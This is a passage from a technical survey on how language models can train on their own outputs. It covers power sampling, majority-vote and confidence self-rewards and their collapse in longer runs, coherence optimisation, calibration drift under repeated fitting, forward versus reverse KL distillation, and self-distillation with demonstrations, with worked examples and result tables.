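*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) points out that a sampling method by Karan and Du, which improves a model's reasoning without training it, also targets this power distribution. A penalty of $1/3$ gives an exponent of 4, the same as three rounds with a frozen scorer.

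For answers longer than one token, lowering the temperature gives a different distribution from the power distribution. The earlier model starts an answer with A 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two endings. It starts with B the other 40% of the time and then has only one ending. At a temperature of $1/4$, the model raises the first token's probabilities to the fourth power and rescales them, so it starts with A 84% of the time. The power distribution with exponent 4 instead does this to the probabilities of whole answers, which are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and gives the answer that starts with B a probability of 61%.

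The difference comes from what follows each token. The power distribution multiplies the weight of a first token by $\sum_z q(z)^\alpha$, where $q(z)$ is the probability of each possible continuation. For A, the sum is $2\times0.5^4=0.125$, and for B it is 1. Tomihari and Sato prove this rule in general. A token loses weight if its continuations are spread out. Temperature doesn't have this effect because it rescales only the next token's probabilities. An exact sampler would have to sum over every possible continuation. Karan and Du's sampler approximates the result by repeatedly proposing changes to an answer and accepting or rejecting them according to likelihood, which takes many times the computation of generating one ordinary answer.

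Sharpening raises the likelihood score by construction, but it raises accuracy only if the two go together. If $r^*(y)$ is the true reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[r^*]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\big(r^*,\,\ln\pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

In the three-answer example, the covariance averages 0.045 at the start, so accuracy initially rises by about 4.5 percentage points per unit of exponent. The covariance then shrinks towards zero as probability concentrates on one answer. On questions where the second or third answer is right, the covariance is negative from the start.

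Tomihari and Sato tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They applied power sampling with an exponent of 4 to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. They also fine-tuned the model on its power samples for 500 other problems, a form of self-distillation that doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

| | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
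| Base model | 50.8% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Distilled model | 64.3% | 72.2% | not tested |

Lowering the temperature alone gave 17.5 of the 20.6 points that power sampling added. With ordinary sampling, the distilled model was less accurate than the base model at the low temperature. When both models used the low temperature, training added about four points. As a control, Tomihari and Sato applied power sampling to a network with random weights. This raised its likelihood score, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

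### Distilling the power distribution during training

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, replaced the stored samples with answers that the model writes during training. In each step, the model writes 16 answers to a question in blocks of 64 tokens, and a frozen copy of the base model scores every block. Each answer's weight is its probability under the frozen copy, raised to the fourth power, then divided by the probability with which the trained model drew it. When the weights become too uneven, the sampler drops low-weight answers and copies high-weight ones. The model then trains by log-loss on the finished answers, with weights from the same scores.

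After 300 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had improved as follows on MATH500.

| | Single answer, temperature 1 | pass@4, temperature 1 | Single answer, temperature 1/4 | pass@4, temperature 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 82.0% | 70.1% | 85.0% |
| After training | 73.3% | 88.5% | 78.5% | 86.0% |

Again, lowering the temperature provides much of the benefit without training. When both models use the lower temperature, the gain from training falls from 23 points to 8. Training also raised pass@4, so over four draws the model did not lose solutions it could reach before. But at temperature 1, the gap between pass@1 and pass@4 fell from 32 points to 15, as one would expect if repeated draws had become more alike.

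Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues estimated the exponent by comparing token probabilities before and after training. In a smaller model trained with this method, it was at most 2.02, well below 4. One term in the loss function can lower the exponent further by keeping the model's token probabilities near those of the frozen copy at the low temperature. Without this term, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 4.75 points on MATH500. That model had gained almost nothing from a lower temperature before training, which suggests that it had little left to gain from sharpening.

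Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, the method beat GRPO with an answer key by 3.8 points on MATH500 and 4.0 on GSM8K. Each run generated only 9,600 answers, and both differences are less than two standard errors. GRPO was also at a disadvantage because it learns nothing from a question when all sampled answers get the same reward, which happened in 39% of cases. The comparison therefore doesn't show that likelihood can replace an answer key in a longer run.

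### Majority votes as rewards

A majority vote scores an answer by whether it matches the most common result among the model's own answers. It adds up all the workings that reach the same result, whereas a likelihood score treats each text separately. With 200 draws from the 50/30/20 model, the vote picks the top answer more than 99% of the time. If a loop kept only the winning answers and fitted them exactly, that answer would have all the probability after one round. Reinforcement learning concentrates the probability in many small steps. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that on a single question, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct.

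Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately can at best make single answers as accurate as the original majority vote, but in practice the gains can be larger. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method by Zuo and colleagues, rewards agreement with the majority on the test questions themselves, without using their correct answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, even single answers were right more often than the original vote.

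Wilson and colleagues attribute the extra gain to all questions sharing the model's weights. At practical batch sizes, a question's own training signal accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers, and the rest comes from other questions in the batch. They looked at 76 questions in a training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base on which the majority answer was wrong. To a first approximation, the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The wrong labels pushed the model in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while the correct labels pushed it in a shared direction and added up.

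To test this, researchers compared the direction of each update with the one an answer key would give, using the cosine between them, corrected for sampling noise. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For majority votes, it was 1 within the margin of error on all five models. It also stayed at about 1 when 20% of the true right-or-wrong labels were flipped at random. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, reduced it to 0.29. With 31% flipped by that rule, the update pointed slightly away from the right direction. A systematic bias in a self-score is therefore far more damaging than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

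The final models differed despite agreement at each step. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward and tested the resulting models on MATH500.

| Reward | Gain for a single answer | Gain for a vote among 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Answer key | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

The majority reward captured 90% of the gain for single answers but only about a quarter of the gain for the vote, so in this run it mostly sharpened the model's existing preferences. Still, of 66 hard problems where the majority was wrong at first, 13 had a correct majority after training, about three times as many as fresh samples alone would produce. These problems were not in the training set, so the correction must have come from training on others. Qwen models are a favourable case, since earlier studies found that they improve even under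 rewards unrelated to correctness.

### Gains followed by collapse

Accuracy often collapses in longer runs with a majority reward. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on separate competition questions. With all three training sets, peak accuracy was about double that of the base model. With two of them, it matched the peak reached by training with an answer key. With the third, DAPO (about 17,000 problems), accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level that training with an answer key eventually reached, then collapsed.

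The majority reward jumped at the same time. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which guarantees agreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a milder form of this collapse in Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions. When asked how much sucrose to add to a solution, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and both answers earned full reward. The model could still reason correctly, but the reward had trained it to give final answers that didn't depend on its reasoning.

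Shafayat and colleagues found that stopping early avoids the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires a small set of questions with known answers, even though the training needs no labels.

Sharpening the model's answers to each question towards its favourite for that question doesn't explain why every question ends up with the same answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation. It starts from the finding in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) that training was stable on 128 problems or fewer but consistently collapsed on 512 or more.

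In Ding's model there are $N$ questions, each with two possible answers. The log-odds of question $i$ are

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that question and $v$ is a parameter that all questions share, such as a general tendency to answer 0. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly $v$ affects each question. If a question gives its first answer with probability $p$, a majority vote among three samples pushes its log-odds on average by

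$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This push is zero at 50%, favours whichever answer is ahead, and is strongest when that answer has a probability of 79%.

Suppose half of the questions lean each way. Their pushes on $v$ then cancel. But if chance moves $v$ slightly towards the first answer, the questions that already favour it push harder, and those that favour the other answer push less. The shift grows as long as most questions are still below 79%. Meanwhile each question is also settling on its own favourite, which protects it from the common shift. That process slows down as $N$ grows, because each $u_i$ learns from one question only, while $v$ learns from all of them. With more questions, the shared shift has more time to take over. Ding derives a critical number of questions,

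$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/s)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\left(F_{\max}/F_0\right)},$$

where $s$ is the size of the initial shift, $F_0$ is the push at the start and $F_{\max}$ is the strongest push.

In Ding's simulations, collapse began when $\lambda^2 N\ln(F_{\max}/F_0)$ reached about 2.6. If every question starts 62% in favour of one answer, collapse begins at about 500 questions for $\lambda=0.1$ and 130 for $\lambda=0.2$. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ for a large language model, so these figures only illustrate the formula. In a small Transformer, collapse disappeared when Ding removed the shared direction and returned when Ding restored it. This supports the mechanism, although forecasts of which runs would collapse did no better than predicting collapse every time.

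Ding's account fits what Wilson and colleagues found. Errors from a majority vote are dangerous only once they point in the same direction. Over nine training steps, Wilson and colleagues saw the errors add up slightly faster than they would if their directions were unrelated. This may be an early stage of drift in a shared direction, but their runs ended long before the point where Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse.

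### Confidence as a reward

Several methods reward confidence directly. He and colleagues list rewards based on the probability of the whole answer, the average entropy of the next-token distributions, or "self-certainty", which is the average KL divergence from the uniform distribution over tokens to the model's next-token distribution. All these rewards rise when the model concentrates its probability. They prove that such rewards, like majority votes, move a model towards a sharper version of its initial distribution.

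In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every self-score they tried. The timing of the fall depended more on the base model than on the method or settings. They suggest using the number of steps before collapse as a quick test of how much a base model would gain from reinforcement learning with an answer key. Training on small sets avoided the collapse, even when the model's majority answer was initially wrong on every question, so they recommend self-scores mainly for adapting a model to a small set of test questions.

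Confidence rewards tend to favour the same kind of answer on every question, so their errors are more likely to share a direction. This preference affects the update on every question, while a majority vote errs only where the majority is wrong. On one small Qwen model, Wilson and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.90 for a self-certainty reward, or 0.97 after correcting for answer length, compared with 1.00 for majority votes. On two Llama models, the corrected figure was 0.76 to 0.79.

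### Scoring a set of answers together

A self-score can also judge answers to different questions by how well they fit together. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a list of answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ to questions $s_1,\dots,s_n$ as

$$\chi=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 P(a_i\mid s_i;\ \text{the earlier questions and answers}).$$

This is the log-probability of the whole list when the model predicts each answer given the previous ones. The order of the questions affects it somewhat in real language models, though it wouldn't for an ideal Bayesian learner.

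The most coherent list of answers can contain some that are not the most likely answers to their own questions. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a model predicts which sauces someone has on burgers and fries. There is a 30% probability that the person has mayonnaise on both, and the remaining 70% is split evenly over four combinations without mayonnaise. Mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35% against 30%, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. Sharpening each question separately would therefore never pick mayonnaise. Optimising coherence picks it for both, because that combination has a joint probability of 30%, while mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has 17.5%.

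Finding the best list of answers is intractable, so the algorithm improves the list one answer at a time. It picks a question, shows the model the current answers to the other questions, samples a new answer, and repeats. Sampling at a lower temperature favours more coherent lists. Qiu and colleagues show that a debate between two copies of a model, in which each copy rewrites its argument after reading the other's, is this procedure with two questions. Repeatedly adding a model's own answers to its prompt approximates the same procedure.

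They also prove a guarantee for when some questions have known answers. Among methods that favour lists with a high prior probability, the prior closest to the process that generated the data gives the best worst-case lower bound on accuracy. They take this as a reason to use a pretrained model as the prior. They acknowledge that the best lower bound need not give the best accuracy on typical problems, and that they did not compare coherence with other methods. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) likewise treats a model's internal consistency as a measure of its quality.

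In one early experiment, coherence detected mistakes that likelihood missed. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and convincing but deliberately wrong ones for groups of related mathematics problems. Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, gave the deceptive solutions higher likelihoods. When Qiu and colleagues instead measured coherence, or how much the solutions in a group helped predict one another, the honest ones scored higher.

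They also ran the algorithm with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on sets of 100 GSM8K questions, without changing the model's weights. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. On separate questions, it rose from about 30% to 40%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires an answer key.

A model's answers can be coherent with one another and still collapse. If the answers shown to the model are all 0, another 0 becomes easy to predict. In preliminary runs, Qiu and colleagues saw occasional collapse onto a narrow set of answers that were coherent but often wrong. They reduced it by sampling from an equal mixture of two predictions, one made with the current answers shown to the model and one made with only the original prompt.

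## Fitting the model to its own answers

The fit step does not have to narrow a model. As the earlier identity showed for a filter that passes everything, exact samples from the model's own distribution give no average push in any direction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\ln\pi(y)\big]=\sum_y\pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Suppose a model answers 7 in 70% of draws, 5 in 20% and 3 in 10%. It keeps one adjustable score per answer and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Training on a draw of 7 raises the score of 7 by 0.3 times the step size, and training on any other draw lowers it by 0.7 times the step size. Since 7 comes up 70% of the time, the increases and decreases cancel on average.

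The training updates from a model's own answers cancel only on average, so chance still moves the model a little, and training on the same answers again increases this effect. The updates also cancel only for the model that drew the answers. If the sampler alters the distribution before drawing, the updates push the model in a systematic direction.

### Fitting each answer twice

Sumit and colleagues' loop did both. In each round, Qwen3-1.7B answered every question once, at temperature 1 with top-p sampling at 95%, and then trained on those answers for two passes. Top-p sampling at 95% always picks the most likely token when that token has at least 95% of the probability. This happened at 73% of tokens in the starting model and at 90% after five rounds, so the sampler removed more of the model's entropy as the model sharpened.

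They then removed each departure separately. The table shows how much of the model's entropy on its own answers remained, on average, after each round. The two runs with exact sampling used a single random seed, and the others used three.

| | Top-p 95% | Exact sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 79.5% | 85.6% |
| One pass | 94.4% | 100.3% |

Repetition therefore caused most of the loss of entropy, and truncation caused the rest. With one pass over exact samples, entropy was 0.292 nats per token in round 0 and 0.296 in round 4.

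Training for one pass instead of two also halves the number of training steps, which could explain the difference. To test this, the researchers trained on a random half of the answers for two passes, which takes as many steps as one pass over all of them. The model kept 88.1% of its entropy per round, compared with 94.4% for one pass over all the answers, so repetition reduces entropy even when the number of steps is the same.

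This may follow from the rule that drift grows with the square of the step size. Repeating a step toward one sampled answer moves the model about twice as far and loses about four times as much diversity, whereas a second step toward a fresh answer would only double the loss. One pass over all the answers, two passes over half of them and two passes over all of them should then reduce diversity in the ratio 1:2:4. The measured entropy losses were close to this, at 5.6%, 11.9% and 20.5% per round. But the rule also predicts a loss of about 4% per round for one pass over exact samples, and the single run of that kind showed none. Truncation affected the other three runs, so the close match may be partly luck.

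Long training between rounds also lowered label quality in *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), in which a model repeatedly labels speech and then trains on its own labels. With 50 passes per round, the F1 score on one task fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The loop stayed stable with three or ten passes per round.

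### Confidence drifts while accuracy stays put

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test hardly changed over the five rounds, and overall the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one, fell from 71.1% to 70.4%.

Confidence changed more. Because the base model was so overconfident, Sumit and colleagues calibrated it by dividing its scores by a constant, then used the same constant for the later models. After five rounds, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. On the 20% of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

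The researchers compared several remedies, each with three seeds. Truncated cross-entropy skips tokens to which the model assigns more than 90% probability. Focal loss gives less weight to tokens the model is more confident in. An entropy bonus rewards spread-out predictions. Positive numbers in the last column mean the model was overconfident after five rounds.

| Change to the loop | Entropy kept per round | AUROC | Confidence minus accuracy, in points |
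|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 70.4% | +4.9 |
| Half the answers, two passes | 88.1% | 72.1% | −0.3 |
| One pass | 94.4% | 72.7% | −1.7 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 83.3% | 71.4% | −1.9 |
| Entropy bonus | 85.8% | 71.5% | 0.0 |
| Focal loss | 96.9% | 74.2% | −13.2 |
| Two exact samples per question | 90.2% | 74.2% | −6.9 |
| Half reference answers | 131.3% | 72.0% | −19.0 |

Accuracy stayed between 56.3% and 56.9% in all of these runs. The remedies that kept confidence near its calibrated level did not significantly improve the ranking of answers, and the two that did improve it left the model underconfident. Rescaling with a single temperature can fix most of that underconfidence. The temperature can be chosen without labels, by matching the model's average entropy on the test questions to that of the calibrated base model. Focal loss followed by this correction improved the ranking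 and gave a reasonable level of confidence.

Training only on the more confident half of the answers kept 83.0% of the entropy per round, compared with 88.1% for a random half, and left the model 4.6 points overconfident. This result comes from only one seed, but it is what one would expect from a filter that favours answers the model already finds likely.

Flat entropy does not guarantee stable confidence. The run with one pass over exact samples ended 7.3 points underconfident on the multiple-choice test, although its entropy on its own answers had not changed. The comparison of remedies also covers only one small model and one measure of confidence, based on the letters of multiple-choice options. The loop had no filter, so the remedies might behave differently when filtering against an answer key pushes the model toward correct answers.

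### Raw samples that improve code

Fine-tuning on answers from a sampler that departs from the model's own distribution can also improve the model. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned each model on its own solutions. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs but did not run or check the rest. They tested the models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems.

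| Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@5 before | pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 76.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 88.0% |

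In the four Qwen models, pass@5 rose more than pass@1, so repeated attempts still produced different solutions. The gains were largest on hard problems, where pass@5 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 31.1% to 54.1%.

Zhang and colleagues accept the zero-gradient argument and conclude that the signal must come from how they drew the samples, using a changed temperature and truncation. They distinguish two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, but a tail of wrong tokens shares a little of the probability. At a "fork", several tokens are reasonable because they begin different solutions. Lowering the temperature makes wrong tokens less likely at locks but also reduces variety at forks. Raising it has the opposite effects.

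Truncated sampling at a high temperature affects locks and forks differently. Suppose the sampler uses a temperature of 2, keeps the three most likely tokens, and then applies top-p at 90%. At a lock, the right token has a probability of 96% and forty wrong ones have 0.1% each. The temperature takes the square root of each probability, which leaves the right token with 94% of the top three's total. That is above 90%, so the sampler always picks it. At a fork with three good tokens at 50%, 30% and 16% and the same forty wrong ones, the good tokens end up at 43%, 33% and 24%, and all three are kept. A model trained on these samples gives wrong tokens less probability at locks and spreads probability more evenly among the good tokens at forks. Its overall entropy can fall even though its choices among good tokens become more varied.

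Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct fit this account. After training, the most likely tokens held more of the total probability, and raising the temperature spread the choice among them more than it did in the base model. Tuning the base model's temperature did not produce the gain; its pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% at every temperature tested.

It is less clear why training is necessary. A model that fitted its samples exactly would behave like the base model with the training-time sampling rule and then the test-time rule applied to each token. The researchers compared their method only with ordinary sampling, which uses one temperature and one truncation rule.

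In a stress test, they drew the training samples at a temperature of 2 without truncation, and about 62% of the outputs contained no code. Training on this text still raised pass@1 to 48.1% and pass@5 to 64.0%. A model that fit these samples exactly, decoded at a temperature of 0.9, would behave the same as the base model decoded at 1.8 with the same truncation. So unless the sweep of the base model's temperatures stopped below 1.8, the trained model must have differed helpfully from the distribution it was trained to match.

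Repeated fitting could be part of the reason. The non-thinking models trained for 2,500 batches of 32, or about eight passes over the data. In the stress test, the best results came late in training. The thinking models trained for only 300 batches, or about one pass, and most of them gained less, though they also had less room to improve.

The correctness of the training answers seems to matter less here than one might expect. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) report a similar result in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, using a method that varies the approach to each problem. Training Qwen3-4B on its own varied but incorrect solutions worked better than training it on ordinary samples from a 235-billion-parameter teacher model.

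These code results come from a single round. In later rounds the truncation would compound. A temperature above 1 works against that at the forks, but it is unknown which effect would be stronger.

### Restarting or continuing

Koh and colleagues divide self-taught reasoning methods by which model they train in each round. V-STaR, ReST-EM and the original loop by Zelikman and colleagues restart from the base model. Others continue from the latest model. These include B-STaR, which encourages more varied answers, and Lean-STaR, which proves theorems with a proof checker.

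A simple model shows what is at stake. Let $q_t$ be the distribution of the kept answers in round $t$, and suppose training moves the probabilities a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way toward it. The two designs are then

$$\text{continue: } p_{t+1}=(1-\varepsilon)\,p_t+\varepsilon\,q_t,\qquad \text{restart: } p_{t+1}=(1-\varepsilon)\,p_0+\varepsilon\,q_t.$$

Restarting has the same effect as mixing in a share $1-\varepsilon$ of reference data from the base model, which keeps every answer's probability above a minimum. With restarts and no filtering, a random deviation shrinks to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its size in the next round, which also adds new noise, whereas deviations add up in the continuing loop.

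Restarting protects bad answers too. With $\varepsilon=0.8$ and a perfect check, a model that is wrong half the time is still wrong 10% of the time after any number of restarted rounds. If each round continues from the latest model instead, the error rate falls to 10%, then 2%, then 0.4%. Actual fine-tuning does not mix probabilities this neatly, and what a model learns on one question changes its answers to others, so loops that restart can reach lower error rates than this calculation gives.

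When training fits the data closely, $\varepsilon$ is near 1 and the two designs barely differ. *Break Step* (2026) reports narrowing despite restarts. In each generation, base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters continued 4,200 prompts, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on them for one pass. Although only text passed from one generation to the next, the models lost variety in vocabulary, some much faster than others. These runs reused the same random seed in every generation, so errors could line up across generations. Loops with fresh randomness may lose less variety.

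### Which way the divergence points

So far, each model has learned from sampled answers. If a teacher's full probabilities are available, a student can match them directly, and the developer can choose which divergence to minimise. Minimising log-loss minimises forward KL, $D(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$. Reverse KL, $D(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$, swaps the two distributions.

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters only when the student can't match the teacher or starts far from it. Suppose a student can't tell two prompts apart. The teacher answers A to the first 99% of the time and to the second 50% of the time, and otherwise answers B. Forward KL makes the student average the two distributions, so it answers A 74.5% of the time. Reverse KL makes it take their geometric mean and rescale, so it answers A 91% of the time. The teacher's average entropy is 0.37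 nats, while the student's is 0.57 with forward KL and 0.31 with reverse KL.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that the first of these results is general. Let $z_y$ be the scores that the model's last layer produces. Multiplying that layer by a constant scales all the scores. If training has reached a minimum of the loss, a tiny change of scale cannot improve it, so on average over the training text

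$$\sum_y p(y)\,z_y=\sum_y \pi(y)\,z_y,$$

where $p$ is the teacher and $\pi$ the student. The log-loss is $\ln\sum_y e^{z_y}-\sum_y p(y)z_y$, and the student's entropy is the same expression with $\pi$ in place of $p$. The two are therefore equal:

$$H(\pi)=\text{log-loss}=H(p)+D(p\,\|\,\pi).$$

At convergence, a student trained with forward KL has higher entropy on average than its teacher, by exactly the remaining divergence. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on the open OLMo 2 models and found that each model's entropy closely matched its log-loss on the data it had last trained on.

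Log-loss training can still narrow a model, because the identity compares the student with its training data. If a loop keeps only one answer per question, the data contain no variety for that question, and a model that memorises them has almost no entropy left. A model's expected log-loss on exact samples from itself already equals its entropy, so it can lower that loss only by learning which answers happened to come up. At convergence, its entropy on the training text has fallen to the same level as the loss.

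Reverse KL has no such guarantee. It usually lowers entropy, but raises it when the student cannot come close to imitating the teacher. If the teacher in the example answered A to the first prompt 99% of the time and B to the second 99% of the time, the geometric mean would be an even split, with far more entropy than the teacher's answers.

Distillation with reverse KL usually trains on text the student generates (on-policy text), so either the divergence or the source of the text could explain the low entropy that often follows. Zucchet and Linderman tested the two separately by training a small Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with larger Qwen3 models as teachers. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the student or the teacher generated the text. On-policy text raised entropy slightly, and the choice of divergence had an effect two to three times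 as large. They ran each combination only once, but the pattern was the same for all three teachers.

### Students that copy the whole distribution

In classical self-distillation, a network learns from the output probabilities of an earlier network with the same architecture. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier on labelled pictures, then trained a new one from random weights to match its predictions, and repeated this for up to three generations. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, for four versions of the DenseNet architecture.

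| Network | Original | 1st student | 2nd student | 3rd student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25% | 17.61% | 17.22% | 16.59% |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69% | 16.62% | 16.44% | 16.72% |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16% | 16.26% | 16.30% | 15.50% |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87% | 16.13% | 16.13% | not trained |

The first student always improved on the original, and later generations gave smaller and less regular gains. In the same study, language-model students improved only when they also trained on the real text. Furlanello and colleagues suggest this is because the image teachers had learned their training labels almost perfectly, while the language-model teachers had not come close.

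These classifiers become less confident over the generations. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020) ran ten generations on CIFAR-100 in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, and the average entropy of the predictions generally rose, as did test accuracy. Zucchet and Linderman's identity explains the rise in entropy if training comes close to convergence. Each student matches full distributions with forward KL, so it ends up with its teacher's entropy plus the remaining divergence, and these additions accumulate. The method draws no samples, so no answer can disappear by chance. Softening the teacher's predictions with a higher temperature improved a single student more than ten generations did, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the softer targets.

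Something else narrows instead. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, studied a regression problem in which each round fits the smoothest function whose average squared error on the training data is at most $\epsilon$. The predictions then replace the labels. Any set of predictions is a sum of basic patterns, some smooth and some wiggly, and round $t$ multiplies the strength of pattern $k$ by

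$$\frac{d_k}{d_k+c_t}.$$

Here $d_k$ is larger for smoother patterns, and $c_t$ depends on the allowed error. If $c_t=1$ in every round, a pattern with $d_k=9$ keeps 90% of its strength each round and one with $d_k=1$ keeps 50%. After five rounds they retain 59% and 3%. Mobahi and colleagues prove that the relative gap between patterns keeps growing, so the solution effectively uses fewer and fewer of them.

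The labels shrink in every round while the allowed error stays the same. Eventually the zero function falls within the allowed error, and the solution collapses to it because it is the smoothest function. In an example with 11 noisy points from a sine curve, the first rounds removed noise and improved the fit, later ones flattened the curve, and the solution collapsed after round 3. The test accuracy of image classifiers also rose at first and then declined, over more than ten rounds. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between denoising and forgetting the signal.

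Stopping the first fit early, which allows a larger error, also shrinks the patterns, but it cannot make their strengths more unequal than the ratio of their $d$ values, which is 9 to 1 in the example. With repeated rounds, the ratio between the strengths can grow without limit.

This loss of patterns limits how the predictions can vary between inputs. This narrowing differs from a language model settling on one answer, and the two can go in opposite directions, as the classifiers' rising entropy shows. Some evidence hints that successive students also resemble each other. Furlanello and colleagues improved accuracy by averaging several generations, but *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that averaging networks of the same kind trained independently from scratch works better.

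### A teacher that has seen a correct answer

Recent methods train a language model, the student, using a copy of itself as the teacher and giving that copy extra information. In a method by Hübotter and colleagues, the student writes several answers to a question and a check picks out the correct ones. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student with one of these correct answers in its prompt. Training moves the student's probabilities for every token of its own answers toward the teacher's. This gives much more detailed feedback than a single reward for the whole answer.

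Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, worked out which model this training would end with under ideal conditions. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the base model's probability for an answer and $\pi_0(y\mid d)$ its probability when the prompt contains the correct demonstration $d$. The student minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_d\big[D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid d))\big]+\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

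Written out, this is

$$(1+\beta)\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\pi(y)-\sum_y\pi(y)\Big(\mathbb{E}_d[\ln\pi_0(y\mid d)]+\beta\ln\pi_0(y)\Big).$$

Apart from a constant, that equals $(1+\beta)$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from a distribution proportional to the exponential of the bracket divided by $1+\beta$. The divergence is smallest when the two agree, so the best student is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_d\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid d)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]\right).$$

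The formula has the same form as the one for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but the reward is now how much a typical demonstration raises the probability of the answer. An ordinary reward gives two correct answers the same multiplier, which preserves the ratio of their probabilities, whereas this reward gives a larger multiplier to the answer that resembles more of the demonstrations.

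Suppose a model asked for an odd prime below ten gives 7 in 60% of draws, 5 in 30% and the wrong answer 9 in 10%. Two thirds of the correct demonstrations are then sevens. Assume that seeing an answer in the prompt quadruples its weight before rescaling. With $\beta=0$, the best student multiplies the ratio of 7 to 5 by $4^{2/3-1/3}=1.6$, which raises it from 2 to 3.2. The wrong answer drops from 10% to 5%, so accuracy also improves. If the new model then supplies both the demonstrations and the teacher, the ratio rises to 6.5 in the second round and 18 in the third, whereas ideal reinforcement learning would leave it at 2.

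A KL penalty weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. With $\beta=1$, the first round still raises the ratio from 2 to 2.5. With forward KL and no penalty, the student would match the plain average of the teachers, and the ratio would be 2.4. The ratio would stay at 2 only if the demonstrations supported both answers equally.

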